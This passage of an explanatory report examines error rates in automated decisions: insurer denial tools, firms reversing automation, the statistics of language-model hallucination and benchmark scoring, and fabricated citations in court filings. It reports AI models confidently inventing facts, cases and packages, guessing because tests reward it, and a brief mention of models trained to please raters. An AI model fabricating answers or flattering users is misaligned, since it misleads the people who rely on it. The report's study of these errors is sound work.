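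In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. The patients were enrolled in Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers to cover mostly older people. The families allege that UnitedHealth used estimates from a model called nH Predict to stop paying for care that doctors considered necessary, and pressed its staff to keep to the estimates. Patients filed a similar suit the following month against Humana, which also used nH Predict.

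UnitedHealth says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It says the tool helps families and carers to plan, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but let the families pursue those for breach of contract and breach of good faith. Like the early ruling against Zillow, this ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

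PxDx, used by the insurer Cigna, is simpler. It checks whether the code for a test or procedure matches a list of diagnoses for which Cigna will pay. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) reported that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Nobody can read a medical file in that time, so if the figure is right, these decisions were automated, even though doctors signed them.

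Cigna replies that PxDx is an ordinary sorting tool that uses no AI, speeds up payment for routine procedures and applies only after patients have received treatment. Patients sued in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of their case to continue. The speed of the refusals is evidence of poor review, but it does not show how many were wrong, because a mismatch between two codes might be a good reason to refuse a claim.

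### Why the 90% could be almost anything

The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 claims, 20 patients appeal and 18 of them win. If every appeal is decided correctly, 18 denials were wrong and two were right, but the other 9,980 are unknown. The 90% success rate on appeal is therefore compatible with any share of wrong denials from 0.18% (18 claims), if all the unappealed denials were right, to 99.98% (9,998 claims), if they were all wrong.

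If people appeal a share *a* of denials and a share *r* of those appeals succeeds, the share of all denials that were wrong lies between *ar* and *ar* + (1 − *a*). The width of this range is 1 − *a*, the share of denials that nobody appealed, so a higher success rate raises both ends of the range without narrowing it.

The complaint generalises from appealed denials to all denials, which is valid only if the patients who didn't appeal had equally good cases. Their cases may well have been weaker, since people are more likely to appeal when a doctor tells them that the refusal is clearly wrong. But some patients with excellent cases are too ill or confused to fill in the forms. A successful appeal can also rest on documents that the insurer hadn't seen, in which case the original denial may have been reasonable at the time.

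Figures for all of Medicare Advantage narrow the range only a little. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, found that insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals and at least partly won 81.7% of those appeals. Under the same assumptions, between 9.6% and 97.9% of the refusals were wrong.

An audit is far better evidence, because the auditor chooses the cases. In 2022, the inspector general of the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services published a review of denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had issued during one week of June 2019. Its reviewers sampled 250 refused requests for advance approval and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. For a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way. Common types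 of wrongly refused request included stays in nursing homes and rehabilitation hospitals, the kind of care for which insurers use nH Predict.

A rate of 13% means that many thousands of people a year go without care they should have had, but it is far below 90%. The figure covers denials of all kinds, whether or not software was involved, and predates UnitedHealth's purchase of naviHealth, so the true rate for nH Predict could be much higher. The same audit found that 18% of refused payments met the rules. It attributed most of these errors to staff who overlooked documents and to systems that insurers had programmed wrongly or not updated, so human reviewers are not a safe standard of accuracy either.

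Michigan shows that the upper part of the range is possible too. Claimants there had settled 4,955 fraud cases through appeals, about 7% of the total, and the agency later reversed 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed. The lack of an appeal was therefore poor evidence that a finding was correct. To settle the question for nH Predict, doctors who don't work for the insurer would need to review patients' records for a random sample of denials in which staff had used the model, and for a second sample of denials made without it.

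## Firms that put people back: Ford, Starbucks, Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

A firm can drop its own software when the results disappoint it, an option that claimants and patients don't have with the software that decides their cases. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank changed course in 2025, Starbucks did so in May 2026, and Ford described a similar change the following month. Ford, Starbucks and Klarna kept plenty of automation, and the mistake Commonwealth Bank admitted was about staffing, although news coverage presented all four cases as failures of AI.

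### Ford's engineers and Ford's cameras

Ford hired about 350 veteran engineers over three years (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*). Some were former Ford employees and others came from suppliers. They train younger staff and reprogram AI tools that had worked poorly. Ford's chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, said the company "had been relying more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted (Bloomberg, republished by SupplyChainBrain as *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*). Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly believed that feeding its design requirements to AI would produce a good car.

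Poon was talking about design, not assembly-line checks. TechSpot explains that experienced engineers had left Ford without recording much of what they knew, so the AI tools never learned it. The veterans now hold compulsory weekly reviews to find weaknesses in a design before it reaches a factory. In their published remarks, neither executive named a tool that had failed or said how many defects it had missed.

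The cameras on Ford's assembly lines are separate, and Ford has kept them. MENA TECH describes two camera systems. MAIVS, introduced in January 2024, uses smartphones on 3D-printed stands to photograph each vehicle and check that it has the right parts. AiTriz, introduced in December 2024, checks live video for parts out of place by as little as a millimetre. Ford had 900 AI cameras in October 2025, according to The Mary Sue's *Ford Is Quietly Rehiring Hundreds of Veteran Engineers*, and more than 1,000 by June 2026. If the hiring began in mid-2023, as Ford's "three years" implies, it started before either system was introduced, so the cameras can't explain the first hires.

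### Whether Ford's cars improved

In its yearly survey of new cars, JD Power (2026) counted 152 problems per 100 Fords in the first 90 days of ownership, the best result of any mass-market brand. That was 41 fewer than a year earlier, according to Ford (2026). The industry average also fell, from 192 to 175, so Ford's count would have dropped by about 17 if it had only kept pace with its rivals.

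The other 24 points are a real improvement, but the engineers may not be responsible for it. The survey counts annoyances as well as faults, and better cupholders contributed most to the industry's gain. Ford's biggest gain was in infotainment, which the company credits to better software. Since 2023, Ford has put engineering, manufacturing, suppliers and quality under one manager, replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in its industrial operations and greatly expanded automated software testing. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from more automation.

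Recalls are even harder to interpret. Ford issued 153 recalls covering 12.96 million vehicles in 2025, and 75 covering 14.04 million in 2026 up to 24 September, according to *Ford's Many Recalls Are Leading To Months-Long Waits For Dealer Repairs* (Kalmowitz, 2026). Ford is issuing fewer recalls, but they cover more vehicles, largely because one recall for faulty trailer lights covered 4.4 million.

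Most recalls concern cars that Ford designed years ago. UAW-Ford's *Quality Leadership Message* (2026), a joint notice from the company and its main union, reports that more than 75% of affected customers have older models. Recalls also increase when a company looks harder for faults. The News Wheel's *7.4 Million Ford Vehicles Already Recalled in 2026* (2026) reports that American regulators fined Ford in late 2024 for breaking recall rules, and that Ford later said it had more than doubled its teams of safety and technical experts.

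Some accounts nevertheless blame AI for the recalls, including the AI-written summary in the OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor. The monitor's software classified seven of the entry's 11 articles as reports of harm caused by AI and the other four as background. Of two articles from Bloomberg's own sites, it labelled one as harm and the other as background. One article also mentions fatal crashes that federal investigators examined, but those involved BlueCruise, the driver-assistance system in customers' cars. Linking a recall or an injury to a factory camera would require evidence that the defect was visible when the car passed the camera and that the system missed it.

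### Measuring errors on an assembly line

Ford says its cameras have made millions of inspections, but an error rate can't be calculated from that rough total without a count of errors. Factory inspectors call a missed defect a false accept and a wrongly stopped part a false reject. Engineers can usually reduce one only by increasing the other, because they must choose how suspicious a part has to look before the system flags it.

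Suppose cameras check a million hose connections, of which 1,000 are loose.

| Alarm setting | Loose hoses missed | Good hoses flagged | Share of alarms that are correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 100 | 999 | 47% | 99.9% |
| Strict | 10 | 19,980 | 5% | 98.0% |

The lenient setting is more accurate overall but misses ten times as many loose hoses. If each false alarm takes a worker 30 seconds to check, the strict setting adds about 158 hours of work and catches 90 more loose hoses, or one for every hour and three-quarters. The extra checking is worthwhile for a brake hose but may not be for a windscreen washer hose. Under the strict setting, workers may also stop checking alarms properly once they find that 19 out of 20 are false.

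The factory can measure its false-accept rate by planting known defects on the line. If the cameras caught all 300 planted loose hoses, the upper bound on that rate would be about 1% by the rule of three, provided the planted faults resembled real ones. Showing the same hoses to human inspectors would give the human baseline.

### Starbucks and the missing milk

Starbucks used software for a task that sounds easier, counting milk, syrups and other drink ingredients. In September 2025 it introduced an app called Automated Counting across its North American coffee shops. Staff held a tablet up to the shelves, and the app identified and counted the items using a camera and LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distance. Starbucks hoped this would prevent shortages.

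Employees told Reuters in February 2026 that the app often miscounted, confusing similar kinds of milk and overlooking bottles. In *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment* (Rogelberg, 2026), Carl Addison, a shift supervisor in Washington state, said that when the app counted too many of a product, the shop didn't receive enough of it. Addison said the app "started off not particularly accurate and got less accurate over time".

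Starbucks said in February that the app had improved product availability. When it withdrew the app in May, it said it wanted to "standardize how inventory is counted", according to PYMNTS's *Starbucks Scraps AI Inventory Tool After Counting Errors*. This is plausible because staff already counted other goods by hand, but it doesn't explain why Starbucks abandoned the automated method rather than the manual one. Cunningham (2026) reported for Reuters that the app was tested for years before its national launch. Either the tests didn't reveal the problems or managers thought the problems were tolerable.

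The app's supplier, NomadGo, had advertised 99% accuracy, according to the Miami Herald. Without a definition of accuracy, that figure could describe a very good system or a useless one. In a shop with 100 products, an app that miscounted only one, the same one every day, could be called 99% accurate. If that product were the most popular milk, the shop would keep running out of it. A fair test would compare the app's counts with hand counts of the same shelves.

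Starbucks kept other AI tools, including an assistant that gives staff recipes and helps them fix machines, and software that sets the order in which they make drinks.

### Klarna's 700 agents

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said its chatbot handled two-thirds of customer-service conversations within a month and did the work of 700 people, Gizmodo reported. Tech.co's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* gives the number of conversations as about 2.3 million, but the share as 75%.

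If those were one month's conversations, each of the 700 people would have handled more than 150 every working day, or one every three minutes. So many of the conversations were probably short and simple, unless Klarna assumed that an agent would handle several at once. The conversations made up two-thirds of the total but may have accounted for a much smaller share of the work.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, and that "what you end up having is lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began testing a scheme in which human agents log in and work remotely. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Siemiatkowski hoped the new agents would replace "the few thousand human agents" whom Klarna was still outsourcing. Klarna had therefore used people in customer service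 throughout, and was changing how it employed them.

A spokesperson told Fortune that Klarna was "very much still AI-first", and the company still wasn't replacing most employees who left. *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, published by Klarna investor Sequoia Capital, credits the chatbot with better results than the earlier all-human service. This doesn't necessarily contradict Siemiatkowski's complaint about quality, since a chatbot can be better than people at simple questions and worse at difficult ones.

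### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer simple telephone queries. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. But the Finance Sector Union said in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering staff overtime and telling team leaders to answer telephones.

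Both could be right. If the bot took 2,000 calls a week while customers made 3,000 more than before, staff would have 1,000 more to answer, but 2,000 fewer than without the bot.

Even if the bank's figure was correct, it did little to justify the cuts. Two thousand calls a week divided among 45 people is about 44 each, or roughly one every 50 minutes of working time. Either the calls were unusually long, the employees had a lot of other work, or the bank was cutting more jobs than the bot had replaced.

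The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank reversed the cuts. In a statement to HRD, reported in *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, the bank said that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. It also apologised to the employees and let them choose between staying, moving to another job in the bank and leaving. The bank admitted that managers had made a staffing error, but its statement didn't address whether the bot gave callers wrong answers.

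### Why reversals can't be added up

The figures that these firms and Starbucks' supplier published mostly describe how much work the software did.

| Firm | Published figure | What an error rate would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Ford | Millions of camera inspections | Defects missed and good parts flagged |
| Starbucks | 99% accuracy, from the supplier | A definition of a correct count, and results from ordinary shops |
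| Klarna | About 2.3 million conversations | Wrong answers and unsolved problems |
| Commonwealth Bank | 2,000 fewer calls a week | Callers whom the bot misinformed or failed to help |

A reversal shows that managers were dissatisfied or that somebody forced them to reconsider. Managers may abandon software that makes fewer mistakes than people if its mistakes annoy customers more, and keep software that makes more mistakes if it is cheap enough. If Siemiatkowski had cared more about cost, Klarna would not have reversed course, even if its chatbot had given exactly the same answers.

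Reversals also become public for reasons unrelated to the error rate. Starbucks' employees saw the wrong counts every day and could tell reporters. Commonwealth Bank's workers had a union and access to a tribunal. Ford discussed its past mistakes in the week it topped a quality survey, when admitting them did it little harm. A firm whose customers never discover that a chatbot misinformed them may see no reason to reverse its decision, and a firm that quietly switches off a bad system has no reason to announce it. Firms whose automation works well are also missing from these cases.

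The number of public reversals does not show how often automation fails. If 100 firms automate a task and four publicly reverse the decision, the systems may have failed at five firms or at 40, with the other failures never made public. To find out, a researcher would have to choose the firms before knowing the results and then follow every one.

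## Why language models state falsehoods with confidence, and how often

Researchers can count a language model's errors more easily than they can count how often firms reverse their decisions, because they can ask the model thousands of questions and mark every answer. Many of the errors are fabrications. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

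They trace such answers to two stages of development. In the first, called pretraining, developers train a model to predict text, which makes some false statements unavoidable. In the second, developers train the model further and compare it with rivals in tests that reward guessing.

### Why predicting text produces false statements

In pretraining, developers adjust a model until it gives high probability to text that people wrote. The model can repeat falsehoods in that text, but Kalai and colleagues show that it would produce errors even if every sentence in its training data were true.

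Their proof compares writing with an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. Half the statements in this task are true ones from the same kind of text as the training data, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can do the task because it gives every statement a probability. It marks a statement valid if the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods.

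The model's score on the quiz sets a minimum for the errors in its own writing:

err ≥ 2 × err_quiz − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_quiz is the share of the quiz it gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is as a predictor of text. It is the gap between how often the model produces the statements above the cut-off and how often they occur in real text.

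The factor of 2 comes from considering the two ways a model can fail the quiz. First, it can mark a falsehood valid, which means it gives that falsehood a probability above the cut-off of 1/|E| and writes it at least that often. The falsehood makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the error rate in writing as to the error rate on the quiz. Second, the model can mark true statements invalid because it gives them too little probability to pass the cut-off. A calibrated model still produces statements from below the cut-off as often as real text does, but nearly all of its output there is false because nearly all the statements below the cut-off are false.

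A model asked for a stranger's birthday, with no data about the person, can do no better than give each of 365 dates the same probability. That probability, 1/365, is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model marks every date invalid and gets the true half of the quiz wrong. The formula therefore gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%. This matches the error rate from picking a date at random, which is wrong 364 times out of 365.

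Writing only valid text is at least as hard as telling valid text from invalid. A good model easily passes a spelling quiz and rarely misspells a word because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training data, whereas birthdays follow no pattern.

### Facts that appear only once

The quiz shows that facts without a pattern cause errors, but not how often. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) had already provided a way to estimate the error rate from singletons, the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts are singletons, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

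Suppose the training data mention birthdays 1,000 times. A hundred celebrities account for 800 of the mentions, eight each, and another 200 people appear once. Deleting one mention at random has a 20% chance of removing the only one for that person. By the same reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, the next birthday someone writes about has roughly a 20% chance of being absent from the data. A calibrated model produces birthdays for people whose birthdays are absent about as often as real text does, and nearly all of those it produces are wrong.

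The 20% is a share of mentions. The 200 people who appear once make up two-thirds of the people in this example, but the model's errors are mainly about people who are missing from the data.

The full bound has some deductions. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of singletons, |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays with s = 20% and perfect calibration, 100 million examples give a minimum of 18%, but a million give less than 8%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is close to s, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum from the same assumptions.

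Those assumptions are strict. They require that the training data contain no errors, that each question have only one right answer, written only one way, that the answers follow no pattern, and that users' questions resemble those in the data. False training data or unusual questions should produce more errors. Kalai and Vempala's version also requires that no missing fact be far more likely than the others.

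Calibration is the assumption that matters most for businesses, because later training can remove it. A model that replies "I don't know" where real text would give a date is a worse predictor of text, but it makes fewer false statements. The 20% figure is therefore a prediction about a model that has only been pretrained, and the rate for a chatbot on a company's website could be lower.

Books and articles usually appear many times in the training data, in catalogues, on authors' web pages and in other works. Singletons therefore don't explain invented references either, and Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to make them up. They suggest that the model may lack the capacity to store every title along with everything else. A plain database built from the same data would do better.

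### Tests that reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train a model to follow instructions and avoid known falsehoods. This reduces fabrication, but most of the tests they use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know".

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) presents a revised version of the theory and examines ten influential tests. Nine gave essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave a little, but could still rank an admission of ignorance below an answer containing factual errors.

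They also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, although it is wrong nearly four times as often. Deducting a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini answered almost every question and got slightly more right than o4-mini (21.8% against 20.2%), but nearly all its other answers were wrong.

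A penalty can make abstention worthwhile. Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, the average score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, which would make answering worthwhile above 67%.) An answer with a 50% chance of being right then scores 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average, so abstaining is better. An answer with a 90% chance scores 0.6.

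Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, as some school exams do. The right confidence threshold for answering depends on the job, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about how many people a lift can carry.

Stating the penalty for a wrong answer did not make the models cautious enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero on SimpleQA, which is lower than they would have scored by answering "I don't know" to every question.

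A simple check helped more: the researchers had each model answer twice and kept the answer only if the same model judged the two consistent. Their published scores imply that this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9%, while its correct answers fell from 71% to 61%. A firm that cares about errors would probably prefer the checked answers, but an ordinary accuracy ranking would show only the ten-point drop in correct ones.

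### Why confident wording proves nothing

Sentences of the form "She was born on 4 March 1962" are very common in training data, so a language model learns to write them fluently. But a particular person's date of birth may appear there only once or not at all, so fluent wording is not evidence that the date is correct.

People who don't know a date often hesitate or leave it out, so a listener can reasonably take a specific date as a sign that the speaker knows it. A model may give each possible date a probability of 0.3%, but the user sees one date in a complete sentence, without the probability.

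Those hidden probabilities can still indicate how likely an answer is to be correct. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. OpenAI's charts, which Kalai and Vempala reproduce, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after later training.

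The confidence a model states in words can be much less reliable. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, most models had calibration errors above 70% when Kalai and colleagues reviewed the results. Calibration also differs from accuracy, since a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

Asking a model the same question several times is an easy way to expose some guesses, as DeepSeek's three different birthdays show, but it can't expose an error that the model repeats every time.

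### What looking things up repairs

In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. This supplies facts missing from the training data, including recent ones, and lets a reviewer check the answer against the passages.

Retrieving documents before answering doesn't remove a model's incentive to guess when the search finds nothing useful. The documents may also be wrong, the search may miss the right one, or the model may misread it. Legal research tools that retrieve real cases still make errors. Retrieval may not help with miscalculations either. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The letters were in the question, but the model processes text in tokens such as "EEP" rather than letter by letter. A DeepSeek model that spelled the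 word out before answering gave the correct answer, 1.

Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to contradict a document it has been given, because software can compare the answer with the document and reject a mismatch. Such errors are therefore easier to fix than errors about missing birthdays, but only if somebody builds a working check.

### Errors on facts the model has learned

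Missing facts may cause only a minority of the errors that users now see. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that leading ones, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, had stored 95–98% of the facts in the test but failed to produce 26–34% of them when asked directly. Letting the models reason before answering reduced the failures to 11–12%. More than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors concerned facts it had stored.

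This weakens the singleton argument as an explanation of current errors but doesn't refute the mathematics. Kalai and colleagues allow for errors on learnable facts, which they attribute to "poor models", but that label covers too many possible faults to explain much. Rarity may still matter, since successful recall depended partly on how well known a fact was.

In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) examined the token probabilities of nine models trained to follow instructions, the largest with 72 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). In 16–47% of wrong answers, the model had given at least 20% probability to a first token that fitted the right answer, and this share rose with model size. They conclude that models often fail despite having the answer available.

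The larger figures overstate how often the model had the right answer available when it gave a wrong one. In about 80% of the cases counted, the model's first token fitted the right answer but the rest did not, for instance when it wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model had "Smith" available. The clearer cases, in which the first token was already wrong, made up only 3–10% of all wrong answers.

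They also compared models with and without instruction training. In those clearer cases, the average probability of the wrong first token rose from 31% in the smallest instruction-trained Qwen model to 57% in the largest. It stayed near 30% at every size in models without that training. Instruction training therefore seems to make large models assign higher probability to their answers, whether right or wrong.

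Language models could state falsehoods with confidence even if every test penalised guessing. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and *The System Hallucination Scale* cites research showing that raters prefer answers that agree with them. A model trained this way can learn to give answers that please raters as well as answers that score well on tests.

The evidence that test scores cause fabrication to persist is indirect. The SimpleQA experiment shows that accuracy rankings make a useful check look bad, but not that any developer rejected one for that reason. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* acknowledges that tests "do not directly cause hallucinations". Three of the four researchers behind the theory worked at OpenAI, which has some interest in an explanation that applies to the whole industry. However, OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its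 abstentions lowered its accuracy, so developers can resist the incentive to maximise accuracy scores.

Other theorists go further and argue that fabrication is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale* describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be right about every possible question. Kalai and colleagues answer that a program with a calculator and a fixed list of answers could say "I don't know" to everything else and never fabricate. Both claims can be true because the proof concerns models that must answer. Such a program would be of little use, though, and the practical difficulty is getting a model to abstain on the right questions without abstaining on most of them.

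### Recall of facts: one model, three error rates

Fabrication rates depend heavily on how a test treats abstention. In November 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, which has 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and abstaining scores zero, so answering is worthwhile only when a model is more than 50% confident (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

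It also publishes a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct. This rate is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong.

In May 2026, the website CodingFleet listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 57% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 86%. The hallucination rate applies only to the 43% of questions the model didn't answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions. If it abstained on the other 6%, about 39% of the answers it gave were wrong.

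Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy. The results for two leading models, partly calculated from published scores, show how much the choice of denominator matters.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 5% | 22% |
| Wrong, out of answers given | 7% | 24% |
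| Wrong, out of responses not fully correct | 11% | 69% |

The figures for answers given exclude partly correct answers. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers of any model, but it was wrong more than four times as often as Gemini 4 Carbon. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

A low rate does not always mean that a model is good, because a model can achieve one by almost never answering. On the older set of questions, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate in September 2026, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model cannot earn a high combined score by rarely answering. The best combined score on the older questions rose from 33 in April, as Artificial Analysis reported, to 44 in September, so leading models have become better at recalling facts, abstaining or both.

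### Summaries and impossible requests

Vectara, a software company, asks language models to summarize articles and measures how often the summaries contain claims the articles don't support. In May 2026, its leaderboard listed rates of 1.8% for Ant Group's finix_s1_32b, 3.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano and 6.1% for DeepSeek V3. Vectara reports refusals separately. Another model judges the summaries, so its mistakes affect the rates.

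Abstention matters less here because the model is given the facts it needs. The test also doesn't measure whether the article is true, so a faithful summary of a false article passes, and a summary that adds a true fact from elsewhere can fail.

*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models 270 prompts for computer code to which the correct response was to object. Many of the prompts named a package (ready-made code that programmers download) that doesn't exist. The models wrote code as if the package existed for 94% of prompts about JavaScript packages and 87% of those about Rust, another programming language. The rate was 33% for prompts about non-existent parts of Java. The five largest models did better, but their rates were still 87% for JavaScript, 84% for Rust and 15% for Java.

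All 17 models fabricated something on 11 of the prompts, and at least 16 did on another 22. A firm that has a second model check the first would gain little protection on such requests, since both are likely to make the same mistake.

| Task | Denominator | Treatment of abstention | Rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Responses not fully correct | Lowers the rate | 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, about 69% for Claude Fable 5.1 |
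| Summarising an article | Summaries written | Counted separately | 1.8% to 6.1% for the three models above |
| Writing code that needs something non-existent | Prompts | Counts as the right response | 33% to 94% by type, across 17 models |

These rates can't be ranked against one another. GPT-5.5's 86% leaves out every question it answered correctly, while GPT-5.4-nano's 3.1% comes from a task where the model could read the answer. The questions also differ in difficulty. Artificial Analysis removes easy ones, and the code prompts deliberately ask about things that don't exist, which most users don't do.

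The error rate an employer sees depends on what people ask. Suppose a customer-service chatbot is wrong on 3% of questions that the firm's documents answer and on 60% of those they don't. It will be wrong about 6% of the time if the documents cover 95% of questions, and about 20% of the time if they cover 70%.

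## Invented sources and policies: court filings, consultancy reports and customer service

A fabrication in a test lowers a language model's score, but other people act on fabrications in legal briefs, government reports and replies to customers. Courts have produced the best records of such cases because opposing lawyers check each other's citations and judges publish their findings.

### From *Mata* to *Flycatcher*

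The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury. His lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the decisions, the passenger's lawyers filed what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also invented. Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records that the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023, partly for standing by the fake cases.

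Affable Avenue lost a trademark dispute in New York, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*. Its lawyer, Steven Feldman, filed a motion in June 2025 to dismiss the claims against it. Two days later, Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, sent Feldman a list of faulty citations in the motion. At least 13 of the cited cases didn't exist, and eight real ones didn't contain the words Feldman had quoted. MacMull reported the errors to the court because Feldman had not.

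In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla recounts telling Feldman that a quarter of his cases were invented. He corrected her: "Fourteen out of 60". He said he had lost access to a commercial legal database and had no time to visit a law library that offered one, so he found cases through Google. He said he then ran the brief through three rounds of AI review, using the research tool vLex, the citation checker Paxton AI and then AI once more. He suggested that these checks had introduced the errors.

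Failla didn't believe Feldman. She concluded that AI had invented the cases and that he had never verified them. He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself. If he did run three automated checks, they either missed the fake cases or created them, whereas MacMull found them within two days.

Feldman then submitted false citations twice more. His written explanation to the court attributed a quotation to the *Mata* judgment that came from a law firm's website. In August, he filed a proposed brief citing another non-existent case, although he had cited the correct one earlier in the same dispute. On 5 February 2026, Failla entered a default judgment, so Affable lost without a ruling on its arguments. She left the amount of damages for later.

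Failla wrote that she objected to Feldman's evasive answers and his refusal to verify his work, not to his use of AI. American law generally binds clients to their lawyers' actions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable's remedy would presumably be to sue Feldman for malpractice.

Such a severe result is unusual. Social Science Space reports that about 19% of the incidents in one analysis led to fines and about 2% to dismissal of the case, and that most American fines were below $5,000. In a Louisiana case from May 2026, a clerk found invented quotations in a lawyer's draft. The lawyer asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations and fined the lawyer $1,000, but granted part of his request,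 according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

### Whether software can check citations

Automated checking may still be useful despite Feldman's experience. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested it on 1,300 short texts, mostly excerpts from appeal briefs that lawyers had filed before ChatGPT existed. The researchers planted errors in half of the excerpts, and 1,107 of the 4,499 citations in the test were faulty.

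GPT-5, with tools for searching legal databases, caught 84.4% of the errors. It was good at spotting non-existent cases, but it caught only 53% of wrong page references. It also raised many false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 55%. If both figures cover the same citations, the share of correct flags was

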